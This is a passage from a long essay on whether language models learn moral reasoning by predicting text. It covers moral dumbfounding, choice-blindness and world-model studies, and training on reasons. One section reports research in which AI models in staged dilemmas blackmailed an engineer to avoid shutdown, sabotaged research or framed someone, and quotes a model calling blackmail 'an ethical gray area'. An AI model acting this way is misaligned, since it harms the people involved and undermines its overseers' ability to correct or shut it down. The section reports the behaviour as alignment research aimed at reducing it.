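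Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students had a good reason, namely that they didn't believe the story. The researchers first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, about 25 to the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences.

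They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer insisted to 19 of these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their verdict, but most dropped reasons they had given earlier. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by the original standards. Yet when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not accept that there would be no bad consequences. Most of those asked about the inconsistency explained that they had felt under pressure, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if the story were true.

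A model trained on transcripts of these interviews would learn when people stop mentioning harm, but they may still believe in it after that point.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove of the act. Of 53 students, 14 accepted that the act was harmless and also held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Ten of these 14 had said the act was OK, as one would expect if their verdicts followed their reasons. The researchers interviewed the other four. One changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The last kept both answers and could not or would not reconcile them, which gives a dumbfounding rate of 1 in 53.

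This is a serious problem for the claim that most people had no reasons, but less of a problem for the claim that intuition comes first, since disgust at the act may lead someone to refuse to believe it was harmless. Royzman and colleagues accept that people often infer harm from wrongness, and Haidt had similarly suggested that opposition to abortion might produce the belief that life begins at conception instead of following from it. The third study can't settle whether the students' beliefs or their verdicts came first, because it measured the beliefs four weeks after the verdicts. But it found that doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted disapproval better than disgust did.

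Another finding favours Haidt's view. The online notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a later report by Haidt and Björklund that giving people something extra to hold in mind made them more dumbfounded but did not change their verdicts. If conscious reasoning had produced the verdicts, we would expect the extra mental load to affect those too.

### Principles that people follow but can't state

To judge whether people's stated reasons fit their moral verdicts, researchers need to know what the verdicts depend on. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, therefore wrote 18 pairs of cases, with the two cases in each pair differing in only one respect. In one case, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, so that his body slows it and saves five people. In another, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar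 away from the five but also drops a man onto the other track, where the boxcar hits him. The man's death is the means by which Evan saves the five, but a side effect of what Dennis does.

The 332 participants rated each act on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). On average, they rated Dennis's act half a point more permissible than Evan's. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the difference was statistically significant and in the direction the researchers had predicted. The researchers then showed participants pairs of cases they had rated differently and asked them to explain why. A justification counted as sufficient if it named a real difference between the cases that could account for the ratings.

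| Principle behind the ratings | Sufficient justifications | Unsure how to justify | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than harm by omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |
| Harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it | 60% | 4% | 13% |

People could usually explain why they judged actions more harshly than omissions, but they could seldom explain why they judged harm used as a means more harshly than harm that was a side effect. Some said they must have pressed the wrong button, and some assumed facts that the case had ruled out. Many recognized that physical contact had influenced their judgments but rejected it as a valid reason. One participant felt "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

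These results are better evidence against conscious reasoning than for it. The 81% may have reasoned from the principle when they rated the cases or, as Cushman and colleagues acknowledge, may have worked it out only when they saw the two cases side by side.

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports a large web study in which people's verdicts fitted the doctrine of double effect, the traditional name for the principle about means and side effects. This pattern varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion.

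A language model could learn such a principle even if nobody wrote it down. English speakers follow many rules of grammar that they couldn't state, and a model learns these because sentences conform to them. Verdicts can conform to unstated principles in the same way. Suppose that people on a forum approve of 70% of acts in which the harm is a side effect and 40% of otherwise similar acts in which it is a means, and that the two kinds are equally common. A model that ignores the distinction can do no better than give every act a 55% chance of approval, for an average loss of 0.993 bits. A model that draws the distinction has an average loss of 0.926 bits. This reduction of 0.067 bits per verdict doesn't depend on whether any commenter can explain the difference.

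Such a model might not need to learn much that is specifically moral. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, influence moral verdicts by affecting how people represent events in nonmoral terms. Much ordinary text describes what people did and what they meant to do, so a model could learn these distinctions from stories and news reports and then use them to predict verdicts.

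Here too, a keyword rule might achieve most of the saving if the people who use a victim as a means usually "push" and the others usually "divert". The rule would fail on cases like Evan's, where the harm is a means but nobody pushes anyone.

A model that had learned the principle might still not state it. To predict what people write, it should give the right verdict on Evan and then a confused explanation, as most people do. Its explanation would then be a poor guide to how it predicted the verdict, as can also happen when models explain their own answers.

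The model would also need fewer bits to predict moral verdicts if it learned how physical contact influences them, even though many of the people influenced by contact rejected that influence once they noticed it.

### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found a way to separate people's justifications from the verdicts they had originally given. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether governments should forbid large-scale e-mail surveillance intended to fight crime and terrorism.

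The questionnaire was designed to change some statements after participants had rated them. These statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants turned the page. When they turned back, they saw their ratings next to statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should *forbid* the surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should *permit* it. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two for which the statement had changed.

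Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and about half of the reversed controversies. Slightly more than half of all the reversals went undetected, even when participants' later reports that something had felt wrong were counted as detections, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many of them then argued coherently and unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

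People missed reversals even on questions they cared about. They were more likely to notice when they had given a stronger rating, but even when their ratings were at the very ends of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing.

These justifications support the opposite side from the original ratings, so they cannot be reports of what led to those ratings. The participants seem to have read the verdict on the page and argued for it, much as a left-to-right language model does. Given a transcript of these interviews, such a model could predict the arguments well from the altered answers, without any information about what the participants originally thought.

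However, the study does not show that the participants had no reasons for their original answers. Surveillance can catch terrorists but can also invade innocent people's privacy, and anyone who follows the news knows both. A person may weigh the two, narrowly favour one side, and still be able to argue for the other. Defending the opposite answer well takes some knowledge of the considerations that support it, so a model that learned to do this would know something about moral reasons, but it would not have to know how people decide between competing reasons.

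### When arguments change minds

If justifications played no part in producing moral verdicts, it shouldn't matter much which arguments people hear. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, tested this outside the laboratory with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. They assigned some students to study the ethics of eating meat and the rest, as a control group, to study the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article on its topic, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes. The researchers then looked at what food the students bought.

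Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, meat fell from 52% to 45% of meal-plan spending, according to *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous that covered the results before publication. The researchers saw no sign of a return to old habits in the two months for which they had data.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) cite a separate 2020 study by Jalil and colleagues in which students also bought less meat after learning about its ethics. Schwitzgebel's team extended their own research to another 730 students, who read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it in small groups. Half of them also watched a video with footage from factory farms.

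All of these studies are about meat, so the effect may not carry over to other topics. An earlier review by Schwitzgebel (2013) found no overall effect of ethics teaching on honesty or charitable giving, but it covered only four studies, and he thought the evidence was too limited for a conclusion. Buying less meat is also different from judging that eating it is wrong. A student might accept the argument and keep buying meat, or reject it but buy less because meat has become less appealing.

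Haidt could accept all of this, because his model allows reasons to change other people's verdicts, provided they trigger new intuitions. Rachels's argument might have worked because it made students picture a suffering animal. But Haidt expects such persuasion to be uncommon once both sides have strong feelings, and he compares most moral arguments to shadow-boxing, in which each side hits only the other's shadow.

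The disagreement between Haidt and his critics matters less for a language model, because even on Haidt's account reasons have most of their influence in conversation, and conversation is what gets written down. Suppose someone blames Ana for missing lunch, then changes his mind when he reads that the injured man could have died. He may have drawn an inference, or he may have suddenly pictured the man bleeding. Either way, to predict his next comment, a model has to represent how the injury affects people's verdicts.

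### What people argue about online

These experiments used scenarios, such as runaway boxcars and incestuous siblings, that people rarely write about outside philosophy and psychology. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) studied moral text more typical of the internet. It used 369,161 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 11 million comments judging them.

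The dilemmas range from broken promises to violations of privacy, and the most common kind concerns what people owe each other because of their relationship. More than 80% of the posts involve people with an identifiable relationship, such as friends or relatives. Yudkin and colleagues found that commenters on average judged lying, cheating and other breaches of trust more harshly than acts of harm. Being judgmental came third, although academic studies have often overlooked it. Ana's case would fit among these dilemmas, and the commenters might be angrier that she left Ben without a message than a reader of trolley problems would expect.

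According to a summary by the research group CMLab, another study of the same forum found that most posts concern communication, family, friends, manners and relationships. Philosophers would class many of these as matters of convention. Predicting the replies requires a lot of knowledge about matters such as who should pay for dinner and when someone may skip a cousin's wedding.

The forum also differs from the experiments in that posters describe their own conduct to strangers who will judge it. They choose which facts to include, and they have a strong incentive to mention the ones that excuse them. The commenters have less at stake, so they may be freer to base their verdicts on reasons, but they see only the poster's version. They can also read one another's verdicts, and Haidt's model predicts that this alone will sway some of them.

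Someone defending herself on such a forum might write, "I know I should have texted, but I honestly wasn't thinking about lunch." To predict that sentence perfectly, a model would have to represent the intuition that helping a bleeding man matters more than lunch. It would also have to represent why she concedes that she should have texted, which is that texting would have been easy. And it would have to know that people who admit a small fault are often trying to escape blame for a larger one.

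Moral text therefore reflects, in unknown proportions, people's intuitions, the reasons that change their minds, and the conventions they follow when defending themselves.

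## Experiments in which the process behind the data is known

Nobody knows those proportions, so nobody can compare what a language model has learned about moral reasoning with the actual reasoning. Researchers can make this comparison with simpler data. When they train a model on the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi, they already have the rules or a street map and can look for them in the model. These experiments test the general premise behind the argument from prediction, that a model trained to predict data learns the process that produced them. The premise held up well for one board game but rather badly for planetary motion.

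### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was the list of squares played, coded as 60 arbitrary tokens, with no information about discs, colours or the shape of the board.

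On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To find out what the model had learned instead, they trained a probe, a small separate network, to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's internal activity. At best, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% when its input came from an untrained model.

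A successful probe shows that information is present in a model but, as Millière and Buckner point out, it doesn't show that the model relies on it. Li and colleagues tested this by adjusting the model's internal activity until the probe's output changed for one square of the board, while leaving the list of moves the same. The model's next-move predictions then contained an average of 0.12 errors for the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The edits worked just as well for positions that cannot arise in any legal game, which could not have appeared in the model's training data.

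The simplest probes that Li and colleagues used to read the board, which could only add up weighted values of the model's activity, never got below 20% errors. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same model and found that simple probes do work if each disc is described by whether it belongs to the player about to move, rather than by whether it is black or white. Li and colleagues had looked for the right thing under the wrong description, and someone looking for moral concepts could easily do the same. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and reported that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar internal features.

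### Legal turns and impossible streets

A model can also predict legal moves without representing the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A model that gives every column a probability of one seventh, whatever the position, will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

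They also prove that a model has recovered the rules of such a game if its predictions match the legal moves exactly in every position. Such a model is the perfect predictor from the theoretical argument. The Connect Four model shows that a near-perfect predictor may have learned little.

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. The training data listed each ride's starting point, destination and turns, in that order. They trained some models on the shortest routes, others on the shortest routes with simulated traffic, and others on random drives. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes that the shortest-route model produced for new journeys were the shortest.

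They then tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-drive model, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Two further tests did not require drawing a map. In one, the researchers brought a model to the same intersection by two routes, with the same destination, and checked whether it accepted the same continuations after both. In the other, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it had rated least likely, to force a detour. They ran the same tests on two of Li and colleagues' Othello models, one trained on random games and one on championship games.

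| Training data | Consistent after two histories with the same outcome | Valid routes or games when 10% of moves are forced |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10% | 6% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 5% | 4% |
| Random drives | 50% | 100% |
| Championship Othello games | 0% | 1% |
| Random Othello games | 98% | 99% |

The random-drive model is hard to interpret because it handled occasional detours but was consistent only half the time. When the researchers forced three-quarters of its turns, only 51% of its routes were valid.

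Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside this model. From its internal activity after each legal move, they could identify the correct next intersection 89% of the time, even at intersections they had not used to train their probe. They also edited the taxi's position, as Li and colleagues had edited the board, moving it to an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model's next turn was the one that would reach the destination from there. Inserting a random intersection instead had this effect only 8% of the time.

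Beckmann and colleagues think the model produces bad routes because it loses track of its location. It stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection fades, and the model may take a turn that is legal only at another intersection. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 in the map-drawing test. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Consistency rose only from 52% to 69%, so the model may have other problems too.

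Beckmann and colleagues found much poorer maps when they applied the same methods to the models trained on shortest routes. They could reliably read the taxi's position at 13% of intersections in one model and 17% in the other, compared with over 99% in the random-drive model. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the map is incoherent therefore seems right for the models trained on shortest routes but too harsh for the one trained on random drives.

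### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had worked out that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, and his law also applied to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

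They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999). They then gave it a little further training, this time to predict the force on each planet. A model that already represented gravity should need few examples to do this well, but its predictions were poor. According to Newton, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

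F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance. They recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got a wrong formula. This addresses the objection that the original orbits gave the model no reason to work out a planet's mass, since that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier star.

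They also returned to Othello with a similar test. They labelled a small number of game histories 0 or 1 according to the board they led to, trained models on these labels, and checked whether the models gave the same label to other histories that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer previously trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, and one that had never seen a game scored 0.71. Four other types of network became more consistent after training on games, but all five types, including the transformer, became worse at distinguishing different boards. When the researchers trained one type of network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They wrote that it had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

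*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and nothing in the input showed that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many earlier positions a model received as input.

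When a model was given only the last two positions, a simple probe could recover the gravitational force from its activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it was given 100, the probe recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9) but recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly. The models given 100 positions also predicted future positions more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two.

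Gravity produced the data, yet the models with the lower error represented gravity less well. This is a difficulty for the argument from prediction, because it shows that better prediction doesn't always come with a better representation of the process behind the data. The evidence comes only from probes, so it doesn't show that the two-position models used the force to make their predictions.

The plainest example that Marks and colleagues give is arithmetic, which should be a safer case for the argument. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each cover some of the answers. One neuron they describe promotes answers such as "5" and "05" by following two such rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results that match the pattern 005. Neither rule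 is a method of calculation, but enough such rules together can pick out the right answer. They might still fail on a long written multiplication, where every digit has to be right. Vafa and colleagues cite a similar finding about a model trained on Othello, so a model may use a collection of partial rules even when researchers can read and edit the board inside it.

### Why the results differ

In Othello, mistakes about the board increase a model's prediction loss substantially. Li and colleagues' edits changed a single square, which made two or three of the model's original predictions wrong. Suppose ten moves are legal and equally likely, so that a perfect predictor has a loss of 3.32 bits. A model that is mistaken about one disc might give one of the ten a probability of 0.001 and divide the rest equally among the other nine and an illegal move. Its average loss would be 3.99 bits. The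 mistake adds 0.67 bits on a single move, whereas relying on keywords added 0.15 bits per comment on the invented forum. A model of orbits that represents ellipses instead of forces may have no additional loss.

The variety of the data seems to matter too. Championship players rarely make silly moves, so a model trained on their games gets less practice with the positions that follow such moves than one trained on random games, where they are constant. The random data sets were also much larger than the others, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of variety and quantity. But quantity can't be the whole explanation. The routes with simulated traffic contained 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest routes, and the model trained on them was also much larger, yet it did no better on either test in the table. Beckmann and colleagues likewise conclude that the choice of training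 data had the largest effect on how good a map their models learned.

How well a model appears to do also depends on the test. Training on random Othello games produced an internal representation of the board that researchers could edit and a model that handled forced moves, but it gave a transformer no advantage when it had to use the board for something new. The first two results support the argument from prediction, since they show that the model used the board to predict moves. The third is a greater concern for whether a language model could apply what it has learned about injuries and promises to an unfamiliar decision.

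### From known rules to moral text

Moral text partly resembles the random games, because people vary cases, for instance by having Ben wait for his insulin, and this takes the discussion off its usual route. But people don't choose moral cases at random. They write about choices that someone might make and others might dispute, so hardly anyone discusses whether Ana could have left the man at the roadside because she was wearing new shoes. If most moral text consists of familiar problems with familiar answers, a model trained on it may be more like the one trained only on the shortest taxi routes.

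Unlike lists of Othello moves, moral text also contains explanations. If they are accurate, they could make the considerations behind moral verdicts much easier to learn than the board was. But explanations can misdescribe the considerations behind an answer, as they did when the people in the park defended the opposite of what they had answered. A model could also learn to predict explanations without connecting them to the verdicts.

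Othello games never include an illegal move, so any probability that a model gives to one is a mistake. But people on a forum reach opposite verdicts about the same case. A model that gives a 30% probability to a foolish verdict may have misunderstood the case, or it may have correctly predicted that three commenters in ten will give that verdict, and the loss is the same either way.

The earlier comments in a long discussion reveal much about what the next person will say, just as a long record of positions reveals an orbit's ellipse. A model might predict the fiftieth verdict on Ana better from the previous forty-nine than from the injury and the promise, especially if individual commenters are unpredictable. Low loss on long discussions would then be weaker evidence that the model has learned the reasons than low loss on the first reply would be.

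Without an agreed rule book, researchers have no equivalent of the true board to compare with a model's internal activity. They could still test consistency, which requires only two descriptions of the same facts. Vafa and colleagues did this in ordinary language with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating. But when given two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, it accepted the same further clues after both sets in only 21% of cases. Models newer than GPT-4 may do better.

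The moral equivalent would be to tell Ana's story twice, starting once with the injured man and once with Ben alone in the restaurant. A model that condemned her in one version and approved of her in the other would fail the test. But some people may also judge her differently depending on the version they hear, and a model that had learned to predict those people should change its verdict too.

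## Training experiments that add or reward reasons

Researchers can test whether explanations like those in moral text help a model learn by changing the explanations it trains on and testing it on new cases. Some have added explanations to the training data, and others have rewarded models for producing them. Most of these experiments start with a model that has already gone through pretraining, the next-token training that produces a base model. They are therefore better evidence of what extra training on reasons can add than of what a model learns from ordinary text.

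### Explanations that settle an ambiguity

In an early experiment, described in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents, programs that learn by trial and error, to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. The experiment did not involve morality or a pretrained model. During training, the right object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to look for.

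Agents that learned from rewards alone tended to go by colour, the easiest feature. Other agents also had to predict short explanations. Each agent's explanations always mentioned the same feature, which was colour for some agents and shape or texture for others. The explanations did not change which choices earned a reward. But in the test, more than 85% of the time, these agents chose the object that stood out in the feature their explanations had mentioned.

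Verdicts on Ana's case are similarly ambiguous, because Moore's principle and Ross's both support what she did. If the writers also explain their verdicts, the explanations give a model some evidence of which principle each writer would apply to a new case.

The agents benefited from predicting explanations but not from receiving them as input. This fits the argument from prediction, because a language model has to predict the justifications in its training text. The benefit disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the relevant explanations with random ones that might have come from any room.

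However, a program wrote the explanations and never misdescribed an object, whereas people often misdescribe what led them to a verdict. Since the explanations could steer agents towards any of the three features, one that names the wrong consideration could presumably steer a model just as well, as long as nothing in the training cases contradicts it. The effect may also be weaker in text. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of language tasks by Hase and Bansal, which found no improvement from training models to produce explanations.

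*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models. After pretraining, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, which sets out how a model should behave. Two models given identical further training could then end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec their documents had discussed. As with the coloured objects, the same examples fit more than one lesson, and what else the model had learned to predict determined which one it learned.

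### Advice that changed conduct

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that models sometimes behaved very badly in staged dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

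The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the test and respond to them. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing wrong, but training on these helped surprisingly little. They then generated the responses again with additional instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly within society's rules. They removed these instructions before training, so the training data contained only the scenarios and the new responses, which included more discussion of ethics.

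Finally, they tried training data in which the user, rather than Claude, faced the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave advice. In one example, a power grid's head of computer security wants to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. Claude replies that an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and that he needs to understand why before giving such systems more freedom.

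| Additional training data | Amount of text | Misconduct in the staged dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in near-copies of the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

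Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. It also produced the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment of misconduct. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set of near-copies and found similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference between those sets.

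This result bears on the gap between judging and choosing that Reblitz-Richardson measured, because training the model to explain to other people what they should do changed what it did when the choice was its own. If the model had learned only which actions to avoid in situations nearly identical to the test, advice about power grids would have helped it little. The improvement is therefore some evidence that training on reasons can teach a model something it applies in quite different situations.

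It is weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference. Each time Kutasov and colleagues added ethical reasoning, they generated new responses, so the quality of the conduct and advice changed too. The original responses also included some reasons. In one, an AI system that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. The new responses came from a model instructed to be transparent and to oppose deception, and they may have taught honesty more effectively without teaching much about why it matters.

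The advice raises the same difficulty. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, training on the advice left the misconduct rate at 19%. But the drafts came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution, so they probably contained plenty of reasons, and the comparison is between better and worse advice. To isolate the effect of the reasons, an experiment would have to keep every recommendation the same and remove or shuffle only the explanations.

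The experiments also measure conduct, which can improve without any gain in moral understanding. The model may have become more cautious, or more consistent in acting as the character Claude. The character seems to matter, because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one of the dilemmas when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

The model had also probably learned that blackmail is wrong before it was trained on the advice. Before this training, models that chose blackmail often wrote that it was ethically doubtful but that their goal was more important. One called it "an ethical gray area". These models had already been trained on huge amounts of moral text and could state the relevant consideration, but they still chose blackmail. The training on advice may have taught them to act on that consideration.

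### Reciting principles and living by them

A model trained on an explanation of good conduct might learn only to recite it. Kutasov and colleagues investigated this by training models on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories that described what an AI did and why. The best combination of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

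Kutasov and colleagues then compared how well different models could recall facts about the constitution, answer open-ended questions in line with it, and refrain from blackmail when given an incentive. Models that were better at recall were generally better at the other two. The researchers concluded that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content" rather than simply memorising the text.

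But some of these models had trained on far more text about the constitution than others, which could have improved their recall and their conduct separately. Two other results suggest that a model can recall the constitution without internalising it. Later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the answers to open-ended questions. Models also answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and this difference persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can know which values Claude is supposed to have in the same way that it knows which justifications an admirer of Moore will give.

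Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning aimed at making it harmless. The versions that had already trained on the constitution kept their advantage, though lessons of this kind do not always last.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents about AI systems that chose well, another on documents about AI systems that chose badly, and a third on neither. The documents included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. The researchers then trained all three copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. Afterwards, the copies still differed in the expected order on questions close to the documents. But on most tests of conversation, the copies trained on good and bad choices scored about the same, and no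 copy was clearly better on average in tasks where the models acted more independently.

The two studies differ in the training that followed the documents. Anthropic's later training rewarded good conduct, so the model could use what it had learned about the constitution. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training and trained its model on mathematics and coding. The reasons in the documents may have had too little bearing on those tasks for the training to preserve their effect.

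### Do the new cases have to resemble the old ones?

Kutasov and colleagues' model did well in situations unlike those in the advice it was trained on. Experiments on more ordinary moral examples suggest that such transfer may be unusual. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, used collections of labeled everyday situations. In one situation, someone reminds a coworker who crashed into their car to pay for the repair. The labels give the moral foundation, or general kind of concern (fairness), a rule of thumb (if you crash into someone's car, you should pay for the repairs), and a verdict ("You should").

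The researchers first trained a small language model to name the moral foundation. It labeled the rules of thumb it was trained on almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. On a comparison task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, accuracy approached 100% as they added training examples. On the moral task, which they simplified to two categories for this comparison, increasing the examples from 1,000 to 210,000 did not improve accuracy in one collection and improved it very little in the other.

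Liu and colleagues say this happens because situations with little in common can raise the same moral concern. For example, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking weed are both labeled "authority–subversion". But many people would say that the birthday party case is mainly about cruelty. If the labels are debatable, a model can fail to predict them even though it understands the cases, and more examples won't help.

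They also trained two larger models to predict verdicts, either directly or after writing out a foundation, a rule of thumb or both. For one of these models, Mistral, the table shows how closely the wording of its verdicts matches that of the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model writes before its verdict | Social situations | Conversations with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.230 | 0.071 |
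| Foundation | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.061 |
| Foundation and rule of thumb | 0.463 | 0.306 |

The one-word foundation helped more reliably than the rule of thumb, though the rule is more like a reason someone would give. For the conversations, adding only the rule made the verdicts slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the rules are much longer than the verdicts, which makes the task harder to learn.

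To see how the models handled new cases, the researchers compared each new case with a sample of training cases. More than 90% of the time, the model gave higher probabilities, on average, to the answers from training cases that it represented internally as more similar to the new one. The researchers take this as evidence that the model generalises from similar examples instead of grasping the moral concern. This is not strong evidence, because similar cases usually deserve similar answers, and a person who understood the reasons would show the same pattern.

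The study also found that when a model wrote the foundation first, it relied less on training cases that closely matched the new one. The extra information improved the verdicts, but in most of the comparisons, the cases the model relied on were no more likely to share the new case's foundation. All of the situations had only one foundation, so the study does not cover conflicts like the one between Ana's promise and the stranger's injury.

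### Rewarding the right words

Researchers can also reward a model for producing reasons instead of giving it reasons to imitate. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) tried to teach a small Qwen model to follow one of three moral frameworks: utilitarianism (based on the best outcome), deontology (based on duties and prohibitions) or virtue ethics (based on good character). They trained a separate copy of the model for each framework, using 119 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagree. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. According to the training data, a utilitarian would kill him, while the other two frameworks forbid it.

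The model earned 3 points for choosing the action its framework favoured and lost 1 point for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points, up to a total of 2, for each word in its reasoning that appeared on a list of words associated with the framework. The right choice was therefore worth 5 points with the full bonus and 3 with none of these words, while the wrong choice with the full bonus was worth 1 point.

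An and Du argue that this prevents superficial learning, because points for the words can never make up for a wrong choice. But the model gets the same points whether or not the words have anything to do with its choice, so it could learn to choose like a utilitarian and separately learn to write "consequences" and "overall benefit".

On 50 new dilemmas, the utilitarian copy's score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological copy's from 0.207 to 0.657. Training did not improve the virtue copy, whose best score was the 0.586 it started with. These scores are not percentages of correct choices. They come from the formula

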